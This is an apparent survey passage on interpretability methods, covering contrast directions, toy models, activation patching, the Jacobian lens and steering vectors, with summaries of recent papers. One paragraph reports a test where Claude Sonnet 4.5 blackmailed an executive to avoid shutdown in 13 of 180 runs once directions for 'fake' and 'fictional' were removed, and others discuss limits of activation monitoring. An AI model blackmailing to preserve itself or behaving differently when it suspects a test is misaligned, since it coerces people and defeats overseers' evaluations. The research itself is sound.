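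*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. To see why equal averages are enough, note that with a convex loss, replacing each activation by its class average never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the classifier then gives every input the same output, so it couldn't have beaten a constant guess before the replacement. So r is zero exactly when the label isn't linearly readable, and ablating r̂ removes all the linear information about that label, but the theorem doesn't cover properties that nobody labelled.

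Scoring inputs along r̂ may still predict the label poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes cases where two classes overlap considerably along the difference of means, even though another linear classifier separates them fairly well.

Features that differ only in spread or shape do not contribute to r. If a coordinate is 0 on every recall question and +3 or −3 equally often on reasoning questions, its average is 0 on both sets, but squaring it identifies every reasoning question. A transformer's layers are nonlinear and could use this difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that equal averages don't even force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if a coordinate is 1 on nine out of ten reasoning questions, −9 on the tenth, and 0 on all recall questions, the averages are equal but the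 AUROC is 0.9.

An imbalance between subjects can also hide a real difference. Suppose that, within each subject, reasoning questions score 1 higher than recall questions on some coordinate, and that maths questions score 2 lower than humanities questions. If maths makes up 75% of the reasoning set and 25% of the recall set, the averages are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. r is therefore zero on this coordinate, even though the coordinate separates reasoning from recall in both subjects. He, Li and colleagues found that such differences remain in four image models after the overall average difference is erased. They took 85 pairs of attributes of face photographs and erased the average difference for one attribute in each pair. In all four models, a linear classifier could still detect erased attributes among images that shared the other attribute.

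### A model with four coordinates

A toy model shows these omissions together. Its activations have four coordinates: h₁ marks reasoning, h₂ is a wording cue, h₃ is an intermediate result and h₄ is a value needed for grammar. Reasoning prompts produce (1, 2, ±3, 4), with +3 and −3 equally common, and recall prompts produce (0, 0, 0, 4). The model's output is

y = h₄ + h₁h₃

The difference of means is r = (1, 2, 0, 0), which gives the candidate direction r̂ = r/√5. Every reasoning prompt scores √5 ≈ 2.24 along r̂ and every recall prompt scores 0, so its AUROC is 1. But 80% of the squared length of r̂ lies along h₂, which has no effect on the output. The table gives the output after several interventions.

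| Intervention | Reasoning, h₃ = +3 | Reasoning, h₃ = −3 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Ablate the candidate r̂ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Add r | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Ablate h₂ | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Ablate h₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate h₄ | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Ablating the candidate changes (1, 2, ±3, 4) to (0, 0, ±3, 4) and removes the contribution of reasoning. Comparing only average outputs would miss this, because the outputs on reasoning prompts average 4 both before and after ablation. Adding r to a recall prompt changes nothing at any strength, because the prompt has no intermediate result for h₁ to multiply. A steering experiment can therefore fail even when the model needs the direction.

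If these four coordinates belong to a space with thousands of dimensions, ablating a random direction hardly changes the output, so the candidate is load-bearing on the reasoning prompts by the definition used here. The coordinates h₃ and h₄ are also load-bearing on these prompts, but the candidate includes neither.

The ablation result also depends on the cue always accompanying the marker. A reasoning prompt without the cue, (1, 0, ±3, 4), scores 0.45 along r̂, while a recall prompt with the cue, (0, 2, 0, 4), scores 1.79. A monitor using r̂ would wrongly rank the recall prompt above the reasoning prompt. Ablating r̂ on the reasoning prompt without the cue leaves (0.8, −0.4, ±3, 4), so 80% of the contribution of reasoning remains.

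### Intermediate results in real models

Real models also have item-specific steps like h₃. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They approximated the model's computation with a network of 30 million interpretable features and found a group of them that represented Texas. When they suppressed this group and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The answer to this question therefore depended on the Texas step, although the model also had a shortcut that bypassed it.

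If Texas were the intermediate step in one of 200 reasoning questions, its direction would enter r at 1/200 of its strength on that question. The states, sums and names from the other questions would be diluted in the same way. The average preserves only what the steps have in common, which isn't enough for the model to answer "Austin."

Arithmetic gives similar but weaker evidence. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applied the logit lens to LLaMA 3.2-3B on 4,401 arithmetic prompts. In 63.6% of them, the intermediate result became the highest-scoring token between layers 16 and 27. This shows that the model often represents the intermediate result, but not that the final answer depends on it.

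Other item-specific steps use features that no single direction can describe, such as a circle of weekdays. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations of weekdays and months for calendar arithmetic. They supported this by intervening on the circles. If a reasoning set mentions all seven days equally often, their average lies near the centre of the circle. The difference of means may then indicate that a prompt mentions a weekday, but it contains almost no information about which one.

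Even a list that included both dimensions of the circle wouldn't show how the model's behaviour changes around it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed. The model's behaviour changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, so the circle works more like seven separate states than a continuous range.

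A contrast can also miss a direction if it uses activations from the wrong token or layer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word such as "rabbit" can become active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues steered these features at one token at a time, and the rhyme changed only when they steered at the line break. Recording only the couplet's last token would miss this activity, and averaging over 20 tokens would dilute it twentyfold. Similarly, a direction that the model uses at layer 10 may be absent from a contrast at layer 20.

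Lindsey and colleagues don't offer a complete list either, despite their 30 million features. They say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Why adding contrasts leaves gaps

A researcher can run more contrasts, but each one gives only one vector, for a distinction that someone thought to label. In the toy model, comparing prompts with h₃ = +3 and h₃ = −3 gives (0, 0, 6, 0), which is the missing intermediate result. To run this contrast, the researcher must already suspect that the intermediate result matters and be able to sort prompts by it. A hundred contrasts also span at most 100 dimensions of an activation that may have 4,096.

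For the original toy prompts, no labelling whatsoever would complete the list. Take any group of them, let p be the share of reasoning prompts in it and let q be the average of h₃. The group's average activation is (p, 2p, q, 4), so the difference between any two groups has the form

(Δp, 2Δp, Δq, 0)

The last coordinate is always zero, and the marker and the cue always appear in the ratio 1 to 2, so relabelling can't find h₄ or separate h₁ from h₂. Doing either requires new prompts in which the grammar value changes or the cue appears without reasoning, and the researcher can't tell from the old prompts which new ones to write.

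Comparing variances instead of averages would find h₃, which has a variance of 9 on reasoning prompts and 0 on recall prompts. But if recall prompts also had values of ±3 there, perhaps for remembered facts, the variances would match. The comparison would also miss the grammar value, which has a variance of zero on both sets. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses variation to clean up a contrast instead. It subtracts the average of many class means from one class's mean, then projects the difference onto a subspace that suppresses variation shared with the other classes. This can reduce contamination from topic, style or length. However, the method starts from a difference between averages, so it would still miss h₃ in the toy model.

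### Perfect detection without control

The toy model's cue separates reasoning from recall perfectly but has no effect on the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model. The researchers asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. In a related test, the model still made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things.

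Galeone and colleagues compared two kinds of detection direction with a refusal direction. To build the refusal direction, they averaged the output-matrix vectors for words that open refusals, such as "cannot", and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes". The first kind of detection direction also came from the output matrix, using cautious and confident opening words. The second was the difference between mean activations on invented and real entities.

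| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Output-matrix detector and refusal | 0.12 |
| Difference of means and refusal | −0.06 |
| Output-matrix detector and difference of means | 0.11 |

Both detectors separated the two sets almost perfectly, but they were nearly perpendicular to each other and to the refusal direction. Adding the difference of means made the model refuse less and invent more, the opposite of what a direction for "this entity doesn't exist" should do. Adding the output-matrix detector lowered the share of invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. Turning this detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction worked better. On a separate, harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions.

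Removing the detection component also left the model's next-word prediction almost unchanged. This test seems to cover only the last layer's mapping to words, so earlier layers might still use the signal. The sample is also small, and the signal may reflect spelling differences between invented and real names. However, one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, which is evidence against the spelling explanation. There is good evidence that this difference of means is a poor direction for controlling refusal, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it at all.

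In the same model, contrasting activations did not recover a single direction that controls output format. Gemma normally wraps JSON, a format for structured data, in code-block markers. Adding one direction from the output matrix removed the markers on every query tested, while none of 100 random directions did. The same direction also detected the format, but a direction built by contrasting activations with and without the markers was nearly perpendicular to it.

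Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine between a model's detection and refusal directions to predict whether steering will work. The cosine was 0.20 in Llama-3.2-1B, similar to Gemma's 0.12, but Llama refused all the questions about invented entities without steering. Its refusals must depend on some information about whether an entity is real, so it may use a different detection direction or a nonlinear route.

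Gupta and colleagues found another readable difference with little apparent effect. Mentioning an early time of day moves a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous day, by at most 6.3 degrees on a circle where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event, even though the shift could be read as a continuous representation of time. The prediction changed by one to two hours when they steered along the part of the difference between early and late times that lies outside the circle's plane.

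*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests the distinction more directly. It divides a probe's direction into SAE features, some of which also contribute to the model's behaviour, and ablates them in groups. Ablating the features shared by the probe and the model flipped the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of probe-only or random features. Ablating the probe-only features changed what the probe detected but not the model's behaviour.

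A direction that fails at steering may still matter when removed, as the toy candidate does. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports this pattern for "overthinking", defined as a wrong answer after long reasoning on a question the model usually gets right. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly above the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. None of 29 steering settings noticeably improved the model's accuracy, but erasing the direction lowered it by 3.6 points. Ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The paper also reports that 88% of the contrast vector was shared with a general direction for wrong against correct answers. The overthinking vector therefore mostly represented being wrong in general, and the difference of means makes this kind of merging hard to avoid.

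### Removing a concept's best classifier

Researchers sometimes try to test a concept's role by ablating the direction of the classifier that best detects it. *Null It Out* (2020) pointed out that a new classifier can often recover the concept from the remaining activations, because several directions may partly capture the same distinction. Its method is therefore to train a classifier, remove that classifier's direction from the activations, and repeat until no linear classifier can detect the concept.

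*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains why the first removal does so little. On separable data, the paper's linear classifier, a support vector machine, finds the same widest-gap boundary that logistic regression converges to. Only the points closest to the boundary determine its direction. Removing that direction rules out a perfect linear classifier but may leave a good one. The difference of means, by contrast, uses every point. Removing gender from a set of word vectors took 10 to 15 removals with the repeated method and one with the difference of means.

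That result favours the difference of means over a probe, but the concept may still survive one ablation. A nonlinear classifier identified gender with 81.6% accuracy after Haghighatkhah and colleagues' method, and with 85.0% after the repeated method. In a transformer, attention can also bring the information back from other token positions, so *LEACE* describes a procedure that erases a concept at every layer. If a model kept reasoning after someone ablated a reasoning direction at one layer, it could be relying on a nonlinear trace or on a copy elsewhere.

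In a blog post, Fabien Roger tested gender directions in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. He took pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and swapped only the component of their activations along the direction being tested. If that component carried the gender information, the swap should have changed the model's prediction, for example by making "pink" more or less likely. Probe directions mostly failed this test, so most of the gender information the model used lay outside them. A direction chosen so that removing it prevents linear classification did much better, and partly worked on French sentences although its training data were in English. Roger later noted that the difference of means worked nearly as well as this direction and took far less computation.

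Roger also trained a direction to make the swap itself succeed, and it did slightly better still. A later correction lowers confidence in this result. The trained direction worked much less well on web text with pronouns and names swapped, whereas ablating the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests. Gender still affected the model's output even after Roger removed a direction that had passed causal tests on simple sentences.

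### How patching can make an unused direction look causal

Roger's swap is a form of activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces part of one prompt's activation with the corresponding part from another. To patch a direction v from prompt A into prompt B, the experimenter changes B's activation to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed that patching along a direction v can change behaviour through a direction the model doesn't normally use for the task. This happens when v combines two components: one that differs between the prompts but has no effect on behaviour, and one that affects behaviour but doesn't differ between the prompts. The difference in the first component then causes patching along v to change the second.

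The toy model can produce the same effect. Let v = (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2, an equal mix of the cue and the grammar value. Patching v from the reasoning prompt (1, 2, 3, 4) into the recall prompt (0, 0, 0, 4) gives (0, 1, 0, 5), and the output rises from 4 to 5. Patching either value alone leaves the output at 4, because the output doesn't depend on the cue and the grammar value is the same in both prompts. The patched output also doesn't match the reasoning prompt's output of 7, so checking only whether the output changed would have been misleading.

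Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Højer and colleagues also used. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP so that patching it would make the model choose the other name. Patching reduced the model's average preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they kept only the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix can transmit, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire activation strengthened the preference by 8%, so this MLP was probably not carrying the relevant information.

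The same procedure gave a much more convincing result in the residual stream. The patch reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% without the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can't read. The residual stream is a safer place to patch because all earlier computation must pass through it, whereas information can bypass a single MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at such bottlenecks and checking more than the final output.

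In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects an "illusion" and regard them as facts about how networks represent information. Geiger is an author of both papers. They show that Makelov and colleagues' test can reject a good explanation. In a small network that copies its input, the direction everyone agrees is correct keeps only 20% of its effect when the test removes the part that later weights ignore. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP patch flipped at most 4.2% of the model's predictions. These objections to the test and the label are reasonable, but the toy patch still shows that changing the output by patching a direction doesn't establish that the model normally uses it.

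This problem is less likely with a difference of means than with a direction trained to change the output, because researchers compute the difference without using the output. The risk grows when they adjust a candidate until it has the desired effect.

### What many tested contrasts can achieve

Researchers can answer a specific question without a complete list of directions. To find out whether a model relies on a signal for backtracking, for example, they can run many contrasts with different wording, subjects and token positions, then ablate and steer each candidate against random controls. Prompts that vary one property at a time can separate properties that the original contrast merged. In the toy model, adding recall prompts with the cue gives (0, 2, 0, 0), and ablation shows that this direction doesn't matter. Contrasting the signs of h₃ finds the intermediate result, and contrasting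 prompts with different grammar values finds h₄.

This is a good reply, and it is enough for many purposes. The approach produces a list of the distinctions researchers chose to study, with evidence about which ones affect behaviour on stated inputs. It worked completely in the toy model because we already knew the four coordinates. In a real model, researchers would also need a way to tell when they had found every direction the model depends on.

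One way to check whether the list is complete is to keep only the directions found so far and replace the rest of each activation with its average. If the model's answers change, something is missing. With r̂ alone, the toy model's first reasoning activation becomes (1, 2, 0, 4) and its output falls from 7 to 4, so the list is incomplete. With r̂ and h₃, all the outputs are correct even though h₄ is still missing, because the grammar value never varies on these prompts and the average supplies it. Setting the rest to zero instead would show that h₄ is missing, but in a real model it would create activations far outside the normal range, and any failure would be hard to interpret.

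A list that passes the averaging check therefore accounts for differences among the tested prompts, at the tested positions and layers. Passing can be evidence that certain directions matter there, but not that no others do. This limit matters most for monitoring. If a monitor reads 30 well-tested reasoning directions and none is active, the model could still be working through a problem with an intermediate result that no contrast has isolated.

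## Searches that start from effects on the output

Researchers who contrast prompts start with a label, such as "reasoning", and find out afterwards whether the resulting direction affects the output. Other methods search directly for whatever changes the output, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which property matters. In the toy model with four coordinates, such a search can find the grammar value, which no relabelling of the original prompts could reveal.

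### Jacobians and effective rank

The main tool is the Jacobian J(x), a matrix computed for each input x. Its entry (i, j) is the rate at which the score of token i changes with coordinate j of the activation. Adding a small vector v to the activation therefore changes the scores by about J(x)v. If J(x)v is zero, adding v has almost no effect on the scores for that input.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, use Jacobians to define a layer's causal dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions at that layer that affect the output. They multiply each Jacobian by its own transpose and average over inputs:

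M = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over all inputs x

The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvalue is proportional to the average squared change in the scores after a small push of fixed size along its eigenvector. Dividing the eigenvalues by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the causal dimensionality κ is the effective rank of M:

κ = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Ten directions with equal shares give κ = 10. Two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give only 1.4, because the weaker one counts for less.

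The toy model's output, y = h₄ + h₁h₃, has the Jacobian (h₃, 0, h₁, 1), which is (±3, 0, 1, 1) on the reasoning prompts and (0, 0, 0, 1) on the recall prompts. With equal numbers of both, M has eigenvalues of 4.5, 1.31, 0.19 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the wording cue, which dominated the direction found by the contrast. The other three eigenvectors span exactly the three coordinates that affect the output, so on this model the method does better than any contrast. But κ is only 1.9, although three coordinates matter. Two of the eigenvectors also mix the intermediate result with the grammar value, so M identifies the subspace that affects the output but not the separate variables the model computes with.

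### Counting causally active features

Sarkar and Deka counted causally active SAE features instead of computing M for a real model. They estimated that computing M would take one backward pass per dimension for every input, or about 2,300 per input in Gemma-2-2B. To score each feature, they multiplied its activation by the derivative of the change in the output, which approximates the effect of altering that feature. On 1,000 features, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.838 with the scores from actual interventions. Sarkar and Deka classed a feature as causally active if its average score over 200 texts exceeded a threshold.

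They repeated the count at layer 12 with seven SAEs of increasing size.

| Dictionary size | Causally active features |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

The largest dictionary was 64 times the size of the smallest. It had 15.6 times as many features that were active at all (249,566, up from 15,973), but only 4.35 times as many causally active features. Sarkar and Deka infer that larger dictionaries mostly add features that describe the activations without affecting the output. They assumed that the number of causally active features levels off as N = κ(1 − e^(−m/τ)), where m is the dictionary size, κ is the limit and τ sets how fast the curve flattens. Fitting this curve to the last four counts gave κ ≈ 1,990, or 86% of the layer's 2,304 dimensions.

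The counts themselves don't level off. The last doubling of the dictionary raised the count by 87%, and at 131,072 features the fitted curve predicts about 275 causally active features, but there were 532. The bootstrap interval for κ runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is impossible because an effective rank can't exceed the number of dimensions, which is 2,304. Sarkar and Deka therefore treat their estimate of κ, 1,990, as an order of magnitude. They consider the ratio of κ to the number of dimensions more reliable, because two ways of fitting the curve gave 0.77 and 0.86, but the number of dimensions is fixed, so the ratio is as uncertain as κ. A different measure of how concentrated the scores are gave an effective number of about 280.

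The starting count of 328 comes from the threshold Sarkar and Deka chose, not from a measurement. They set the threshold so that the top 2% of the 16,384 features in the smallest dictionary would pass. They also obtained exactly 328 for the larger Gemma-2-9B and present this as a sign that causal dimensionality does not grow with model size, though they acknowledge that the calibration forces the two counts to be equal. When they applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores, 336 features passed, which is better evidence. But they used only one dictionary for the larger model, so they could not fit a curve for that model.

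The gap between active and causally active features also depends on the threshold. Sarkar and Deka specified in advance that the causally active count should grow less than tenfold at four or more of five thresholds. It did at only three, so they report the check as failed. At a tenth of the chosen threshold, the count grew by a factor of 21.4, more than the number of active features did. They attribute this to noise among features with tiny scores. In an appendix, they report growth by a factor of only 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the factor of 12.3 at three tenths of the original.

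Even an accurate count would not give the number of distinct directions, because several features can lie along nearly the same one. The count also rose to 28,801 with a different series of dictionaries, in which more features were active per token. Sarkar and Deka built a small artificial model with 50 known causal directions in 64 dimensions and trained 24 SAEs on it. None of the SAEs recovered any of the directions, even when a cosine of 0.3 counted as a match. Sarkar and Deka conclude that their method does not recover a causal basis.

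Which features pass also depends on the text. In Pythia-70m, Sarkar and Deka looked for 56 features that earlier work had linked to subject-verb agreement. On prompts that tested agreement, the top 5% of features included 55 of the 56, but on general text the method found only 4% of them. This is good evidence that anyone listing directions that affect the output has to state which inputs they used.

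The estimate is still a useful warning that a search may need many contrasts. Even if κ were 545, the lower end of its interval, a hundred contrasts would span less than a fifth of that many dimensions.

### The Jacobian lens

A method with readable results comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), its researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives each word in the model's vocabulary (strictly, each token) its own direction at every layer. They computed the directions in three steps:

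1. For one layer and one token position, they calculated how a small change in the activation would change the final-layer activations at that position and every later one.
2. They averaged these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gave one square matrix per layer.
3. They multiplied this matrix by the output matrix, which turns final activations into token scores. Each row of the product is the direction for one token.

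One method assigns each token the direction that, averaged over many contexts, most raises that token's score at the current position or later in the text. Ranking tokens by the dot product of their directions with an activation shows which ones the activation makes the model more likely to output. The method needs no labelled prompts. It refines the logit lens, which ignores how the layers between the activation and the output would change the activation.

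Averaging the Jacobians can miss a direction whose effect depends on the rest of the activation, as a general reasoning direction's might. Effects of opposite sign cancel in the lens, whereas they add up in M because M squares each effect before averaging. On the toy model's reasoning prompts, the average Jacobian is (0, 0, 1, 1). The reasoning marker is missing because it raises the output when the intermediate result is +3 and lowers it when the result is −3. The contrast on these prompts gave (1, 2, 0, 0), so the two methods find entirely different coordinates. The researchers average to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its use in a particular context.

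There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens directions together can span the whole activation space. The J-space is a smaller set, made up of activations that are a sum of a few lens directions with non-negative weights. The sum usually includes at most 25 directions, since about 25 were active above chance at a typical position. The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Its contents made sense only in layers roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readings were mostly noise, and later ones became predictions of the next word.

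### Swapping unspoken concepts

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" was among the top words in the lens, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the part of the activation perpendicular to both unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

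They repeated the swap on 50 questions that need one unstated intermediate fact, replacing that fact with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17%, so the "spider" direction is unlikely to have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

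To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers computed another direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. They could compute this difference of means because they already knew which concept each question required. They then split each vector into its J-space part, which accounted for 10 to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in 6% of cases.

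These results are strong evidence that the model's answers depend on unspoken intermediate concepts when the questions require them. They also make a short general list of such directions less plausible, because the concepts change with the problem. One question depended on "spider" and another on "China". For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens readings of Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Averaging over many questions dilutes each of these concepts, for the reasons given in the previous section. The lens avoids this by reading one activation at a time, but a researcher has to repeat the reading for every new question.

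### Suppressing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token position of Sonnet 4.5. They kept directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect its unspoken concepts more than its immediate output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions that require an unspoken intermediate concept fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and finding answers in a given passage, so the ablation did not cause a general failure.

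Performance on GSM8K problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations. If so, a direction's importance depends on the style of answer as well as the question, and the model relies on different directions in the two cases that a contrast between step-by-step and direct answers compares.

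Another suppression experiment used a test scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens readings included words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model replied. Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this kind, it did so in 13. These directions affected the model's decisions, but a general contrast between reasoning and recall would probably not isolate them.

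### What lies outside the J-space

The lens directions are not a complete list either. Some of the best evidence comes from the same researchers, who gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged the "Spanish" and "French" directions. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. It must have also represented the language elsewhere and used that representation for writing.

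Line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right places, so it was keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens readings, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked the model for the length, and then the same swap changed its answer. The researchers describe processing that bypasses the J-space as automatic, but say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

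The basic lens can also name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. This may be one reason some swaps fail. In a test of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers (for example, a country's capital or language), swapping the subject worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures were cases where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens, and swaps of number words failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens.

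The lens also lists active words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model combines them. The researchers consider the lens a useful addition to monitoring, but say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is enough, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Another way to start from the output is to train a direction to improve it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues froze all of a model's weights and added one adjustable vector, initially zero, to the residual stream after a layer, at every token. The model wrote 16 answers to each maths problem, and reinforcement learning adjusted the vector to make above-average answers more likely. This requires a way to check answers, but no examples labelled as reasoning.

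The table gives average accuracy in percent on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sampled decoding picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

| Training | Qwen: sampled | Qwen: greedy | Llama: sampled | Llama: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| All weights | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |
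| One vector per layer | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |
| Best single vector | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |

(The greedy results reported for Llama with a vector at every layer are identical to the sampled ones on every benchmark, probably by mistake, so the table omits them.)

With sampling, the vectors gave Qwen 97% of the gain from training all the weights, and a single vector at the best layer gave 87%. The single-vector figure is somewhat inflated because the layer was chosen by its score from about 30. Part of the gain comes from making the model less random. Greedy decoding alone took the untrained Llama from 11.7% to 21.5%, two thirds of the way to the fully trained model's sampled score. When all the models decode greedily, the vectors still give Qwen 84% of the gain from full training.

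Qwen's last-layer vector mainly raised the probability that an answer would begin with "To", and this accounted for much of its effect. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, the untrained model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step". Adding the word directly to the prompt is a control that was missing for He and colleagues' "Let" feature.

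Vectors at earlier layers did better than the last-layer one and are harder to explain. The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer worked mostly through the final MLP. It favoured "To", and also words such as "calculations" over "solution". Most single layers gave similar accuracy, so Sinii and colleagues checked whether the vectors were all versions of one direction. They tracked the change each vector caused through the later layers and found that it soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained there. At two middle layers, they also trained new vectors constrained to be perpendicular to the originals, and these gave lower accuracy. The direction therefore matters within a layer, but different directions at different layers can give much the same improvement.

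Training returns the vector that best serves one reward and doesn't identify any other directions the model relies on. The vector is also the same for every problem, so the frozen model must still compute "spider" and any other intermediate result itself. Sinii and colleagues did not ablate the trained directions from the original models, so there is strong evidence that adding the vectors improves answers but little evidence that the untrained models depended on these directions. Makelov and colleagues' patching experiments showed that a direction trained to change the output can work through a route the model doesn't normally use.

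### Searching for causal concepts without labels

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for recovering several directions at once. It looks for directions that have to change for the model to behave differently, and needs neither concept labels nor contrasting prompts. It relies on the assumption that a change in behaviour requires changes to only a few underlying concepts. Under a particular version of this assumption, the method provably separates the concepts instead of returning mixtures of them, which is the kind of guarantee that contrasts lack. The method also recovered the true factors in artificial and partly artificial data. The case study on a language model concerned refusal, where the relevant difference in behaviour is easy to state. The assumption is less plausible for reasoning, since two different answers to a maths problem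 may differ at many steps. Even if it held, the guarantee would cover only the concepts that distinguish the chosen behaviours.

### Evidence in favour of contrasts

Some of the best support for contrasting prompts also comes from tests that measure effects. In preliminary experiments on three models in 2026, researchers gradually rotated activations towards different directions and measured how much a later layer changed. Contrastive directions for English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female produced a strong response at much smaller angles than random or SAE directions.

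Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, developed this into a more demanding test. Models barely respond to very small perturbations, possibly because they must suppress the interference that superposition causes. If a model suppresses interference but lets real features through, it should respond more readily to a push along one feature than to an equally large push divided between two features. They turned activations at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B, usually layer 2, towards pairs of directions mixed in different proportions. For each mixture, they recorded the angle at which the resulting change near the end of the model passed a threshold.

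They summarised the results with an exponent p. Suppose each of two directions reaches the threshold on its own at angle α₁. An equal mixture then reaches it at an angle α given by

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

If p = 2, the mixture needs the same push as either direction alone, so neither direction is special. If p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push. The table gives the average exponent for each kind of direction. MELBO directions come from an earlier method that also uses no labels and searches for the directions that most change a later layer. Random differences are differences of means between sets of unrelated texts.

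| Kind of direction | Average p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE, most active features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
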